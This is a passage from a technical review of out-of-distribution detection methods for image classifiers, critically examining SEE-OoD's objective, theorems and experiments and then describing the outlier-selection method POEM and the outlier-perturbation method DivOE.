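3. Draw new random vectors, compute the average score of the images they produce, and move the generator's parameters one step uphill while the classifier stays fixed. Do this $n_g$ times.

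After the last round the generator has no further use. The classifier becomes the detector, with the usual kind of threshold.

The generator never receives a real outlier. The outliers influence it only through the classifier, whose scores they have helped to shape, and this is the "supervised" part of supervised exploration. Song and colleagues argue that this indirect influence encourages exploration. The generator has to match the outliers' scores, not their appearance, so the objective allows its samples to look quite different from the collected outliers. It doesn't ensure that they will, because it has no term that measures variety or distance from those outliers.

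A more basic limitation is that the generator moves towards inputs the classifier is already unsure about. A shoe that the classifier labels "pizza" with 96% confidence has a score of 0.04, so a generator producing such a shoe would move away from it. Inputs like this are the detector's worst misses, but SEE-OoD doesn't search for them directly and can reach them only if the uncertainty around other inputs spreads to them.

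For image datasets, the classifier was a DenseNet, a standard 100-layer image network, and the generator enlarged 96 random numbers step by step into an image of 28 or 32 pixels a side. The researchers used a more complex generator than Lee and colleagues had, so that it could produce complicated images. They updated each network once per round because extra updates brought little benefit and made training much slower. A batch usually contained 64 familiar images, 64 generated images and up to 32 real outliers, so when only four real outliers were available, every batch contained the same four.

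### An illustration with two outliers

To show what exploration might look like, Song and colleagues trained a small classifier on points in a plane. The familiar data form three round clusters, one per class, centred at (4, 3), (3, 5) and (3, 1), each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The outliers come from a fourth cluster with the same spread, centred at (1.5, 6), about six standard deviations from the nearest familiar one. They trained the classifier on 1,000 points from each familiar cluster but only two outliers, then tested it on 1,000 new points from each of the four clusters.

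The researchers compared WOOD with two settings of SEE-OoD, which they meant to favour one network or the other:

| | Classifier-dominant | Generator-dominant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on real outliers, $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on generated samples, $\beta_z$ | 0.001 | 100 |
| Classifier updates per round | 2 | 1 |
| Generator updates per round | 1 | 3 |
| Classifier learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
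| Generator learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Song and colleagues then coloured the plane by Wasserstein score. When the classifier was dominant, only points near the two training outliers had high scores, though the rejected area around them was larger than WOOD's. They describe this as WOOD with data augmentation. When the generator was dominant, the generated points ended up far from the training outliers, and the rejected area was again larger than WOOD's. They argue that a dominant generator can obtain high scores even far from the training outliers, so it keeps generating points in new areas, which the classifier then learns to reject.

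The maps are the only evidence of an advantage for SEE-OoD here, because WOOD and both versions of SEE-OoD detected every test outlier at the 95% threshold. Those outliers came from the same cluster as the two training outliers, so the experiment did not test whether rejecting a larger area helps to detect outliers elsewhere in the plane. WOOD also used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times that of the SEE-OoD classifier. This difference may explain part of the contrast between WOOD and SEE-OoD in the classifier-dominant setting, where generated samples have a thousandth of the weight of real outliers.

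A larger $\beta_z$ makes the classifier respond more strongly to generated samples but hardly changes the generator's steps, which is not quite what the names of the settings imply. Both networks train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. The generator's entire loss is $\beta_z$ times a score, so multiplying $\beta_z$ by a constant scales its gradients equally, and Adam largely cancels the change. The generator's speed depends on its learning rate and its number of updates.

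With real data, the researchers found this balance hard to control. Setting $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ above $\beta_z$ no longer guaranteed that the classifier would dominate. There were too many combinations of weights to search systematically, so they chose the weights for the image experiments using intuition from the illustration.

### The sign of the third term

According to the explanation of the maps, the classifier learns to give high scores to areas the generator has explored. The printed objective has the opposite effect. Its third term has a plus sign and the classifier minimises the total, so each classifier update lowers the scores of the generated samples.

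The same sign appears in the algorithm, so it is not just a slip in one formula. It also follows from Song and colleagues' own analogy with a GAN. Real outliers replace real images and generated samples replace fakes, so the discriminator scores real outliers high and generated samples low. This does no harm in a GAN, because people usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator, but SEE-OoD keeps the discriminator, so whatever it has learned about generated samples becomes part of the detector.

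The effect at a single point is easy to work out. Let $q(x)$ be the density of real outliers at a point $x$ and $g(x)$ the density of generated samples. Away from the familiar data, the point contributes

$$\big(\beta_z\, g(x) - \beta_{\text{OoD}}\, q(x)\big)\, S(x)$$

to the classifier's loss. Close to the real outliers the second part wins, and the classifier learns to be unsure. With the image weights, generated samples would have to be more than 100 times as dense as real outliers to reverse this. But where there are no real outliers, $q(x)$ is zero, and any generated sample pushes the classifier towards confidence. If the selfies were the only real outliers and the generator came up with a shoe, the printed objective would train the classifier to label the shoe confidently as one of the four dishes.

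An example in the paper's appendix is meant to recover the original objective for a fixed generator, but the third term comes out with its sign reversed, as $\beta_z (1 - \min_k p_k)$. This equals $0.99\beta_z$ for a prediction of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and $0.75\beta_z$ for a uniform prediction, so minimising it makes the classifier less sure about generated samples. The error comes from a general definition, which applies the third function to $1 - p(x)$ instead of $p(x)$. With two classes, $1 - p(x)$ is still a valid distribution with the probabilities swapped, and the result is the printed term with its sign reversed, plus a constant. With three or more classes, $1 - p(x)$ no longer adds up to one. The proof of Theorem 2 also has a sign error, where maximising the score becomes maximising the top probability, although the conclusion in the next line is correct.

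Song and colleagues submitted the preprint on 12 October 2023. Its record lists one version and no code, so it remains unclear which sign they used in the experiments. In the generator-dominant setting, generated samples have 100 times the weight of real outliers. Under the printed sign, this should have made the classifier confident wherever the generator went, so the larger rejected area in the maps fits the written explanation better. The maps are not conclusive, because they show only the end of training, and a generator that learns faster than the classifier could stay in high-scoring areas under either sign.

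If the written explanation matches the code, the two networks cooperate on the third term. The generator finds inputs for which the classifier's output is somewhat uncertain, and training the classifier makes its output more uncertain there. This also slightly raises the uncertainty for neighbouring inputs, the generator moves on to those, and the rejected area grows outward from the real outliers. Lee and colleagues' generator and classifier cooperated in a similar way, but without starting from real outliers. Cooperation is a plausible way to explore, but it is no longer the minimax game that the SEE-OoD paper's theorems concern.

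### Theorem 1: generated samples score at least as high as real outliers

The first theorem holds the classifier fixed and considers the best possible generator $G^*$ for it:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[S(G^*(z))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[S(x')\big]$$

The proof is that a generator could reproduce the real outliers, which would give it exactly their average score. The best generator must therefore do at least as well.

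The theorem is correct, but it barely restricts what the generator produces. If one input has the highest score, a generator that always outputs it is optimal. With a poorly trained classifier, that input could be a familiar one, such as a blurred photograph of soup. So the theorem establishes a minimum average score but doesn't show that the samples are varied or novel.

### Theorem 2: the claimed optimum

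The second theorem describes the optimal classifier and generator, assuming both networks can represent any function. The classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct class for every familiar input and makes a uniform prediction for every real outlier. The generator produces only inputs for which the classifier's prediction is uniform.

Song and colleagues prove this by solving for the generator first. The highest possible score is $1 - 1/K$, so they fix the generator's term at that value while they optimise the classifier. But the term isn't constant, because a generator that can produce any input will produce the ones that score highest under the current classifier, and that maximum changes with the classifier.

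Keeping this dependence changes the result. Write $s$ for the average score of the real outliers and $S_{\max}$ for the highest score that the classifier gives to any input. Since $S_{\max}$ is at least $s$, the two outlier terms satisfy

$$-\beta_{\text{OoD}}\, s + \beta_z\, S_{\max} \ \ge\ (\beta_z - \beta_{\text{OoD}})\, s$$

If $\beta_z$ is larger than $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$, the right-hand side is smallest when $s$ is zero, which means the classifier is completely confident on the real outliers. This applies to the illustration's generator-dominant setting, which has three classes, $\beta_{\text{OoD}} = 1$ and $\beta_z = 100$. At the claimed optimum, $s$ and $S_{\max}$ are both 2/3, and the two terms sum to $-2/3 + 200/3 = 66$. A classifier that is fully confident about every point in the plane has $s = S_{\max} = 0$, so its two terms sum to 0, and its classification loss can also be zero.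 It therefore beats the claimed optimum under the printed objective, even though it is useless as a detector.

The claimed optimum also fails for continuous classifiers. The classifier above has to jump from one class to another without passing through any uncertainty. The theorem allows this because it covers all functions, but a neural network's output changes continuously. Where the top class changes, two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 1/2 and the score is at least 1/2. The lowest possible total is then 49.5, when the real outliers and the class boundaries all have a score of 1/2, which is still below 66.

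The image experiments avoid this problem by using the weights $\beta_{\text{OoD}} = 0.1$ and $\beta_z = 0.001$. The right-hand side of the inequality becomes $-0.099\,s$, which is lowest when the real outliers have the highest possible score, and the claimed optimum reaches this bound. The theorem's conclusion is correct for these weights and in the classifier-dominant setting, even though its proof skips a step.

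### Why the optimum doesn't require exploration

Even with suitable weights, the theorem determines the classifier's predictions only on the familiar data and the observed outliers. Once the classifier's prediction for those outliers is uniform, $S_{\max}$ is as high as it can go, and the predictions for all other novel inputs don't affect the total. Outlier exposure also leaves those other predictions undetermined.

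The generator doesn't close the gap, because it can simply copy the observed outliers. They have the highest possible score, so no other samples would do better. The classifier has no reason to change either. With a copying generator, the outlier terms are

$$-0.1\, s + 0.001\, s = -0.099\, s$$

and a uniform prediction on the outliers is still best. SEE-OoD has then turned into WOOD with an outlier weight of 0.099 instead of 0.1.

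For idealised networks under the printed sign, training can settle only when the generator copies the real outliers. Suppose the generator puts some of its samples where there are neither real outliers nor familiar data. By the formula for a single point, the classifier can lower its loss by becoming confident there. Those samples then score less than the real outliers, so the generator can improve by moving them back. If the sign were reversed for the classifier, a generator that had moved elsewhere could stay there, and a larger $\beta_z$ would no longer spoil the optimum, but copying would still be just as good.

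In their appendix, Song and colleagues write that SEE-OoD is guaranteed to explore and to improve detection whatever equilibrium it reaches. The copying generator is a counterexample, because it is an equilibrium of their objective and explores nothing. Any exploration has to come from training, while the networks are still far from the optimum and a classifier that is uncertain about one input tends to be uncertain about similar ones. That can happen, but only experiments can show whether it does.

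Theorem 2 has a second part, about the distance between generated and familiar samples. It assumes that a small change in the input can change the prediction only by a limited amount, at most $\alpha$ times the size of the change. At the optimum the score is 0 on familiar inputs and $1 - 1/K$ on generated ones, so any two of them must be at least

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

apart. Generated samples therefore never coincide with familiar ones, and Song and colleagues conclude that they can't harm classification. The argument holds at the optimum. It doesn't cover the samples that the generator produces along the way, and for a network whose predictions change abruptly, with a large $\alpha$, the guaranteed distance may be too small to matter. A generator that copies the real outliers keeps the distance as well.

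### Theorem 3: how many outliers the guarantee needs

The first two theorems are about complete distributions of inputs, but training uses finite samples. The third links the two. It compares the lowest loss that a classifier can reach on the samples with the lowest loss it could reach on the full distributions, and it bounds the difference by $\varepsilon$. The condition is that the familiar data, the real outliers and the generated data each include at least

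$$m \ \ge\ \frac{C\, p\, (u - l)^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p / \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Here $p$ is the number of parameters in the classifier and $u - l$ is the range of values that the relevant term of the loss can take. $L$ and $L_\phi$ limit how fast the classifier's output changes with its parameters and how fast the loss changes with that output. The constant $C$ has no stated value. If the condition holds, the bound fails with a probability of at most $e^{-p}$.

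The proof gives a minimum number of real outliers even if $C$ is unknown. For any one setting of the parameters, it limits the probability of a large error to $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 m / 18(u-l)^2}$. Keeping this below $e^{-p}$ requires more than $18\,p\,(u-l)^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For the outlier term, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ must also be smaller than $u - l$, since a larger one would permit errors as big as the whole term. The proof therefore requires more than 18 real outliers for every parameter. Accepting a higher probability of failure would not reduce this number much, because the proof has to cover a grid of parameter settings whose size grows exponentially with $p$.

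The small network in the two-dimensional illustration has 771 parameters, so the guarantee would require about 14,000 outliers, but the researchers used two. A DenseNet with the standard layout has about 769,000 parameters and would require about 14 million. The image experiments used between 4 and 4,096 outliers per class from at most ten classes, for a total of at most about 41,000. The familiar training sets, with roughly 30,000 to 63,000 images, are also far too small, and only the generated samples are in unlimited supply.

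Training may still succeed when the condition isn't met. Neural networks often generalise well from far fewer examples than such bounds require, and a sharper proof might need fewer. But the theorem doesn't support the method when real outliers are scarce, which is the case Song and colleagues designed it for. The theorem also fits badly with their remark that networks can reach the optimum of Theorem 2 in "over-parameterized settings". Such networks have more parameters than training examples, while Theorem 3 requires many more examples than parameters. In the same remark, they present the theory more modestly, as a source of intuition about how training behaves.

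A corollary extends the bound to every generator that appears during training, as long as the number of rounds is not extremely large. Song and colleagues conclude from this that training can reach the optimum of Theorem 2. However, the theorem and the corollary compare only the lowest losses that any classifier could reach, and don't show that alternating gradient steps will find such a classifier.

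The full distribution of outliers in Theorem 3 is only the distribution from which the researchers drew their examples. If they collected only selfies, the guarantee would cover the loss on further selfies but not on shoes, even with 14 million examples.

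## What the SEE-OoD experiments show

In Song and colleagues' image experiments, SEE-OoD clearly outperformed the other methods once it had about 16 real outliers in total, even when they came from only one of the two novel classes in the test. With eight or fewer outliers, it sometimes did worse than a classifier trained without any.

### Five pairings and two regimes

Every method used a 100-layer DenseNet as its classifier. Song and colleagues paired familiar and novel images in five ways. In three, the novel images came from classes held out of the familiar dataset, and in the other two they came from a different dataset.

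| Familiar images | Novel images | Familiar test images | Novel test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 | MNIST digits 1, 7 | 4,983 | 2,163 |
| FashionMNIST, eight classes | FashionMNIST bags, ankle boots | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| SVHN digits 0 to 7 | SVHN digits 8, 9 | 22,777 | 3,255 |
| MNIST, all digits | FashionMNIST, all classes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | SVHN, all digits | 10,000 | 26,032 |

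MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags from an online shop. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) offered it in *Fashion-MNIST* as a harder replacement for MNIST.

The splits within one dataset are a harder test than telling clothes from digits. Song and colleagues present them as a new and more realistic kind of test, but researchers in open-set recognition had already used such splits.

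The number of training outliers rose in eleven steps, from 4 to 4,096 per novel class. In Regime I, the training outliers include every novel class that appears in the test. In Regime II, used only for FashionMNIST and SVHN, they come from just one of the two novel classes in the test. Only Regime II can show whether exploration helps with a novel class missing from the training outliers.

The researchers ran the experiments three times and reported average detection rates, with mean deviations for WOOD and SEE-OoD only. They also compared SEE-OoD with energy fine-tuning and with five methods that train on no real outliers, including the energy score and VOS, but not with outlier exposure. Energy fine-tuning used the same few outliers as SEE-OoD, rather than the broad collection of photographs that Liu and colleagues used. The experiments therefore test SEE-OoD when outliers are scarce, and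 do not show whether it would beat a method trained on a large and varied set of outliers.

### Regime I: every novel class in training

Two of the five pairings were too easy to separate the methods. On MNIST, the energy score detected 99.1% of the novel digits without any outliers, so other methods could improve on it by only about 20 images. With MNIST as the familiar data and FashionMNIST as the novel data, the Mahalanobis distance detected every novel image. CIFAR-10 against SVHN left slightly more room for improvement. With four outliers per class (40 in total), the detection rate at 95% was 99.1% for SEE-OoD, 98.7% for energy fine-tuning and 95.8% for WOOD.

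The differences were much larger on the other two splits. These are the detection rates at 95%:

| Novel classes | Outliers per class | Energy fine-tuning | WOOD | SEE-OoD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST bags and boots | 4 | 75.34% | 72.33% | 79.37% |
| | 8 | 84.80% | 78.25% | 99.85% |
| | 64 | 95.55% | 95.88% | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 98.58% | 99.47% | 100% |
| SVHN digits 8 and 9 | 4 | 81.54% | 59.91% | 59.01% |
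| | 8 | 81.87% | 69.20% | 95.45% |
| | 64 | 91.24% | 86.66% | 99.88% |
| | 4,096 | 97.60% | 98.10% | 100% |

With eight outliers per class on FashionMNIST, SEE-OoD missed an average of 3 of the 2,000 novel images, while energy fine-tuning missed 304 and WOOD 435. SEE-OoD did slightly better with these 16 outliers in total than WOOD did with 8,192. Across all five pairings and eleven sample sizes, SEE-OoD did worse than at least one of the other two methods only twice, on SVHN with four outliers per class and on MNIST with 512.

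Song and colleagues suggest that WOOD and energy fine-tuning reach a performance limit because they do not explore. The Regime I results are at least as consistent with both methods improving more slowly, since they were still improving at 4,096 outliers per class and had little left to gain.

### Regime II: one novel class missing

In Regime II, the training outliers were all bags on FashionMNIST and all eights on SVHN. Ankle boots and nines appeared only in the test. The detection rates at 95% cover both novel classes together:

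| Outliers in training | Number | Energy fine-tuning | WOOD | SEE-OoD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST bags | 4 | 69.40% | 50.07% | 48.28% |
| | 8 | 70.08% | 52.08% | 71.27% |
| | 16 | 71.23% | 56.60% | 97.98% |
| | 64 | 70.38% | 65.88% | 98.83% |
| | 4,096 | 70.32% | 66.15% | 99.18% |
| SVHN eights | 4 | 75.79% | 52.04% | 46.35% |
| | 8 | 79.82% | 57.09% | 42.68% |
| | 16 | 81.57% | 64.13% | 84.64% |
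| | 64 | 88.14% | 75.77% | 98.42% |
| | 4,096 | 91.24% | 88.13% | 100% |

On FashionMNIST, using a thousand times as many images of bags made almost no difference to energy fine-tuning. WOOD with 4,096 bag images performed about as well as the plain energy score without outliers, which detected 65.25% of the same test images. This looks like the overfitting that Lee and colleagues found with images of house numbers.

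Song and colleagues do not report the two classes separately, but a lower limit for the unseen one follows from the totals. The test has 1,000 bags and 1,000 ankle boots, so the total rate $T$ is the plain average of the rate for the seen class, $s$, and the rate for the unseen class, $u$. Since $s$ cannot exceed 100%,

$$u = 2T - s \ \ge\ 2T - 100\%$$

With 4,096 bags in training, SEE-OoD must have detected at least 98.4% of the ankle boots, compared with minimums of 40.6% for energy fine-tuning and 32.3% for WOOD. WOOD's actual detection rate was probably close to its minimum. In Regime I, with the same number of outliers per class, WOOD detected at least 98.9% of the bags. If it did as well on bags here, it detected only about a third of the boots.

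The boots are a hard test because the familiar classes include sneakers and sandals, which presumably look more like ankle boots than bags do. A detector that learned only to recognise bags would be little better at detecting boots. With only 16 bags, SEE-OoD still detected at least 96% of the boots.

The unseen nines in SVHN were easier for the other methods to detect. Eights and nines are about equally common in the test set, so by the same arithmetic, with 4,096 eights in training, WOOD detected at least roughly 76% of the nines and energy fine-tuning at least roughly 82%. SEE-OoD detected all of the nines.

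### Too few outliers

SEE-OoD needs a minimum number of outliers, and with fewer it can perform worse than a method that uses none. With eight images of the digit 8 as training outliers, it detected 42.68% of the novel SVHN digits, compared with 79.82% for energy fine-tuning. The plain energy score, which needs no outliers or special training, detected 72.72%, about 30 points more than SEE-OoD.

In both regimes and on both datasets, SEE-OoD's largest improvement came between 8 and 16 outliers in total. Regime I has two novel classes, so four outliers per class makes eight. In Regime I, the detection rate rose from 79% to almost 100% on FashionMNIST and from 59% to 95% on SVHN. In Regime II, it rose from 71% to 98% on FashionMNIST and from 43% to 85% on SVHN. WOOD gained between 4 and 10 points over the same steps. The paper doesn't explain the jump. The researchers changed SEE-OoD's batch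 sizes and the generator's learning rate on SVHN only from 32 outliers upwards, so those changes can't be the cause.

Sixteen outliers may not be enough for other data. On SVHN in Regime II, SEE-OoD needed 64 to pass 98%. A developer with only a handful of outliers and no large test set would find it hard to tell whether they had enough to be past the jump.

### The spread between runs

Averages over three runs hide a good deal of variation, especially when the threshold lets 99% of familiar images through. These are the detection rates at that threshold in Regime II, with mean deviations in brackets:

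| Outliers in training | Number | Energy fine-tuning | WOOD | SEE-OoD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST bags | 8 | 50.23% | 38.43% (0.99) | 33.80% (5.97) |
| | 16 | 51.97% | 41.30% (0.80) | 85.97% (8.54) |
| | 32 | 53.81% | 46.05% (0.57) | 86.75% (9.67) |
| | 4,096 | 55.64% | 53.52% (0.72) | 97.62% (2.51) |
| SVHN eights | 8 | 48.73% | 16.82% (0.42) | 11.83% (2.56) |
| | 16 | 51.00% | 23.71% (3.72) | 52.57% (4.61) |
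| | 32 | 58.31% | 32.44% (0.76) | 65.48% (9.10) |
| | 4,096 | 73.70% | 69.25% (0.41) | 99.96% (under 0.1) |

On FashionMNIST with 32 bags, the three runs detected an average of 86.75% of the novel images. Their mean deviation was 9.67 points, but one run was 14.5 points from the average. This follows because deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the farthest of three runs is as far from the mean as the other two combined, which is 1.5 times the mean deviation. That run can't have been above the average, because it would then have exceeded 100%, so it must have detected about 72% of the novel images, while the other two averaged 94%.

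Even the weak run was well ahead of energy fine-tuning's 54%. The result for 32 eights on SVHN is less clear. One run was about 13.7 points from the average, at either 52% or 79%, and the lower value would put it below energy fine-tuning. Song and colleagues repeated the runs because adversarial training is known for such instability, but three repetitions are too few to show how often a bad run occurs, which matters to a developer who trains only one detector.

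SEE-OoD's advantage on the unseen class is also clearer at the stricter threshold when there are many outliers. With 4,096 bags, the minimum detection rate for ankle boots is 95.2% for SEE-OoD, 11.3% for energy fine-tuning and 7.0% for WOOD.

### How much of the gain comes from exploration

Song and colleagues conclude from Regime II that the gain comes from exploring during training. To establish this, they would need to train the same classifier in the same way but without the generator. WOOD comes close to that control because its loss is the SEE-OoD loss without the third term, but the researchers trained the two differently:

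| | WOOD | SEE-OoD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes over the training data | 100 | 16 |
| Familiar images per batch | 50 | 64, or 50 when outliers were scarce |
| Outliers per batch | up to 10 | up to 32, or 10 when scarce |
| Adam's first momentum setting | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The number of passes may matter most. A classifier trained on the same 16 bags for 100 passes is more likely to memorise them than one that stops after 16 passes, so some of WOOD's weakness on ankle boots may come from training too long. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, but only a run without the generator could show how much they contribute.

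It is also unclear how the generator would produce the gain, because its samples have little weight and the sign of the third term is in doubt.

The choice of settings may also have favoured SEE-OoD. For WOOD, the researchers kept the settings of Wang and colleagues, who had used the same network and mostly the same datasets, and did not change them with the number of outliers. For SEE-OoD, they chose the weights by intuition and varied the batch sizes and learning rates with the dataset and sometimes with the number of outliers. They do not explain which data they used to make these choices. If they looked at detection rates on the test classes, the supposedly unseen class would have influenced the settings, and the results would be somewhat too favourable.

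SEE-OoD's effect on ordinary classification is hard to judge because the paper gives no accuracy figures. Song and colleagues write only that all the methods reached state-of-the-art accuracy on familiar images.

### One unseen class in each of two datasets

Each of the two datasets in Regime II has ten classes, so there are 90 ways to choose one novel class to show in training and another to hold back. The researchers tried one of the 90 on each dataset. They did not swap the two classes, so there is no result for a detector trained with ankle boots as the novel class and tested on bags.

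The choice can matter a great deal. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) studies what happens when an anomaly detector trains on labelled anomalies of one kind and then encounters others. On three real datasets, including FashionMNIST, it compares detectors trained only on normal data with versions that also had some labelled anomalies. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the labelled anomalies improved detection of some unseen kinds and reduced it for others. These detectors treat all normal data as one group instead of classifying it, so the results don't carry over directly to SEE-OoD, but they do show that one pairing of a seen and an unseen class is weak evidence about other pairings.

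The experiments support a fairly narrow claim. Given 16 or more images of bags, SEE-OoD learned to reject ankle boots far better than WOOD or energy fine-tuning did, and given 64 or more images of eights, it also had an advantage on nines. In both cases, the class missing from training came from the same small dataset as the training outliers and the familiar images. None of the experiments tested a detector on novel images from a different dataset than its training outliers.

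Several statements in the paper also don't match its tables. The text reports a perfect detection rate for SEE-OoD on FashionMNIST with eight outliers per class, but the table shows 99.85%. The text also says that WOOD and energy fine-tuning could not match this even with 8,192 outliers per class, but the tables stop at 4,096. According to Xiao and colleagues, each class has only 7,000 images, 6,000 of them for training, so an experiment with 8,192 would have been impossible. The paper also lists 60,000 training images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. These look like careless errors, and none changes the ranking of the methods.

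Independent results would be more useful than a closer reading of the tables, but more than three years after the preprint appeared, no one seems to have published a replication of SEE-OoD, a later comparison that includes it, or an application that uses it. Song and colleagues also appear not to have published a journal version. Without their code, anyone repeating the experiments would have to write the program from the paper.

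## Other methods that search beyond the outliers at hand

SEE-OoD trains a generator to look for new outliers. Other methods select from a large pool of collected images, alter the outliers or the network, or steer an existing image model. Researchers have rerun some of these methods and found that the results depend heavily on the setup.

### POEM: choosing outliers from a large pool

Most images in a large outlier collection teach a classifier little. A food classifier may already be unsure about a photograph of a galaxy, so training on it would help less than training on a photograph of a cake, which is closer to the familiar dishes. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) selects the outliers that lie closest to the boundary between familiar and novel inputs.

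Nobody knows where this boundary is, so POEM treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the money between the machine that looks best so far and machines that might turn out better. POEM uses Thompson sampling, a strategy from 1933 in which the gambler draws one plausible set of payouts at random from current beliefs and plays the machine that is best in that set.

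In POEM, the uncertain quantity is a weight vector $w$ that turns the classifier's features $h(x)$ into one logit, $w^\top h(x)$. A positive logit means "outlier", a negative one "familiar", and zero lies on the boundary. POEM estimates $w$ by Bayesian linear regression, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for familiar images (probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05). The result is a Gaussian distribution over possible boundaries:

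$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2} A^{-1} \Phi\, t,\ A^{-1}\big), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the features of recently used images, $t$ contains their targets, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the targets, and $\Sigma$ is the prior covariance of $w$. Each pass over the training data has four steps.

1. Draw one $w$ from the distribution.
2. Compute $w^\top h(x)$ for a pool of 400,000 outliers and keep the 50,000 with logits closest to zero.
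3. Train the classifier on the familiar images and these outliers, using the energy fine-tuning loss.
4. Update the distribution of $w$ with features from the last four passes.

A greedy method would use only its single best estimate of the boundary. Suppose the food classifier's pool contains a cake with an estimated logit of 0.5, known almost exactly, and a shoe with an estimated logit of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The greedy method always chooses the cake. With random draws, the shoe's logit falls between −0.5 and 0.5 about one time in eight, and the shoe is then chosen first. Its features enter the regression with a target of 3, the uncertainty about it shrinks, and later draws are more likely to select other images. The variance of a logit is $h(x)^\top A^{-1} h(x)$, which is largest in directions that recent training images have hardly covered, so the random draws vary most in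 those directions.

The bandit analogy is loose in one respect, because a gambler observes a payout while POEM gives every chosen outlier the same target, however close it is to the boundary. Ming and colleagues explain that they have no easy way to obtain the true probability.

They compared POEM with random and greedy selection on six sets of novel images. The greedy method was NTOM, which Chen and colleagues had proposed in 2021 and which trains the classifier to put outliers in an extra class. These are the average detection rates at 95%, converted from FPR95:

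| Selection | Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Outlier exposure | 90.3% | 80.5% |
| Random | Energy fine-tuning | 95.4% | 80.8% |
| Greedy (NTOM) | Extra class | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Thompson sampling | Extra class | 97.2% | 82.9% |
| Thompson sampling (POEM) | Energy fine-tuning | 97.5% | 84.9% |

With the training loss held fixed, Thompson sampling beat random selection by 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 and greedy selection by 2.9. Tripling the number of random outliers had almost no effect (80.8%) but raised training time from 5.0 to 8.9 hours, compared with 10.3 hours for POEM. None of these comparisons keeps POEM's boundary model and replaces only Thompson sampling's random draw with the best estimate, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from exploration and how much from a better boundary model.

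Ming and colleagues also offer a theorem on why outliers near the boundary help, but it gives this claim little support. The theorem gives a lower bound on how well a simple classifier separates two Gaussian clusters, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound improves as $\epsilon$, the average distance of the chosen outliers' logits from zero, gets smaller. But the theorem assumes that $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is much larger than $\sigma$, and then $\epsilon$ hardly matters. If $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10\sigma$, reducing $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0 improves the bound by less than 1%. The theorem also assumes that novel inputs come from the same cluster as the outlier pool.

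POEM can only select outliers that are already in its pool. When Ming and colleagues halved the pool, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.5% to 95.8%. The lower rate is barely above the 95.4% that random selection reached with the full pool, though they call the method insensitive to pool size. They acknowledge that synthetic outliers may be better when the pool is small or very different from the familiar data.

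### DivOE: altering the outliers

A developer without a large pool can try to get more out of the outliers already collected. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, change some of the outliers so as to raise the model's loss on them. Write $\ell(\mathcal{D})$ for the average outlier exposure loss on the given outliers $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{D}+\Delta$ for an altered version of them. The method, DivOE, replaces the outlier term with

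$$(1-\beta)\,\ell(\mathcal{D}) + \beta \max_{\Delta}\big[\ell(\mathcal{D}+\Delta) - \ell(\mathcal{D})\big]$$

The balancing factor $\beta$ is meant to set how much the altered outliers count. The expression multiplies out to $(1-2\beta)\,\ell(\mathcal{D}) + \beta\max_\Delta \ell(\mathcal{D}+\Delta)$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the coefficient on the original outliers' loss is zero, and above that it is negative, which would reward the classifier for being confident about them.

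The version that Zhu and colleagues actually train avoids this problem. It takes a batch of $n$ outliers, alters a fraction $r$ of them, and adds the two average losses:

$$\frac{1}{n-rn}\sum_{\text{unaltered}} \ell(x) + \frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{altered}} \max_{\delta}\, \ell(x+\delta)$$

In this form, $r$ sets how many outliers are altered but not the weight of either group, because each average counts in full. The method finds $\delta$ in several small steps. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and a final correction keeps the image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

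$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

The outlier exposure loss is high where the classifier is confident, so these steps go in the opposite direction from SEE-OoD's generator. They start from a selfie with a uniform prediction and move toward a slightly different picture that the food classifier would confidently label "pizza". Training then makes the classifier unsure about that picture too. Zhu and colleagues observe that the alterations hardly ever change what an image shows, even with $\epsilon$ at 0.15, when the noise is visible. The altered selfie is still a selfie, so it remains an outlier, but this also means that DivOE doesn't discover new kinds of object.

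The researchers reran the earlier methods with Tiny-ImageNet as the outliers for the CIFAR classifiers and a subset of the larger ImageNet-21K for the ImageNet classifier. In every case they fine-tuned an existing classifier instead of training one from the start. The average detection rates at 95% were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | 86.2% | 72.3% | 38.1% |
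| Energy fine-tuning | 81.9% | 72.1% | 33.1% |
| NTOM (greedy) | 82.2% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| POEM | 82.2% | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| DivOE | 88.3% | 75.2% | 39.9% |

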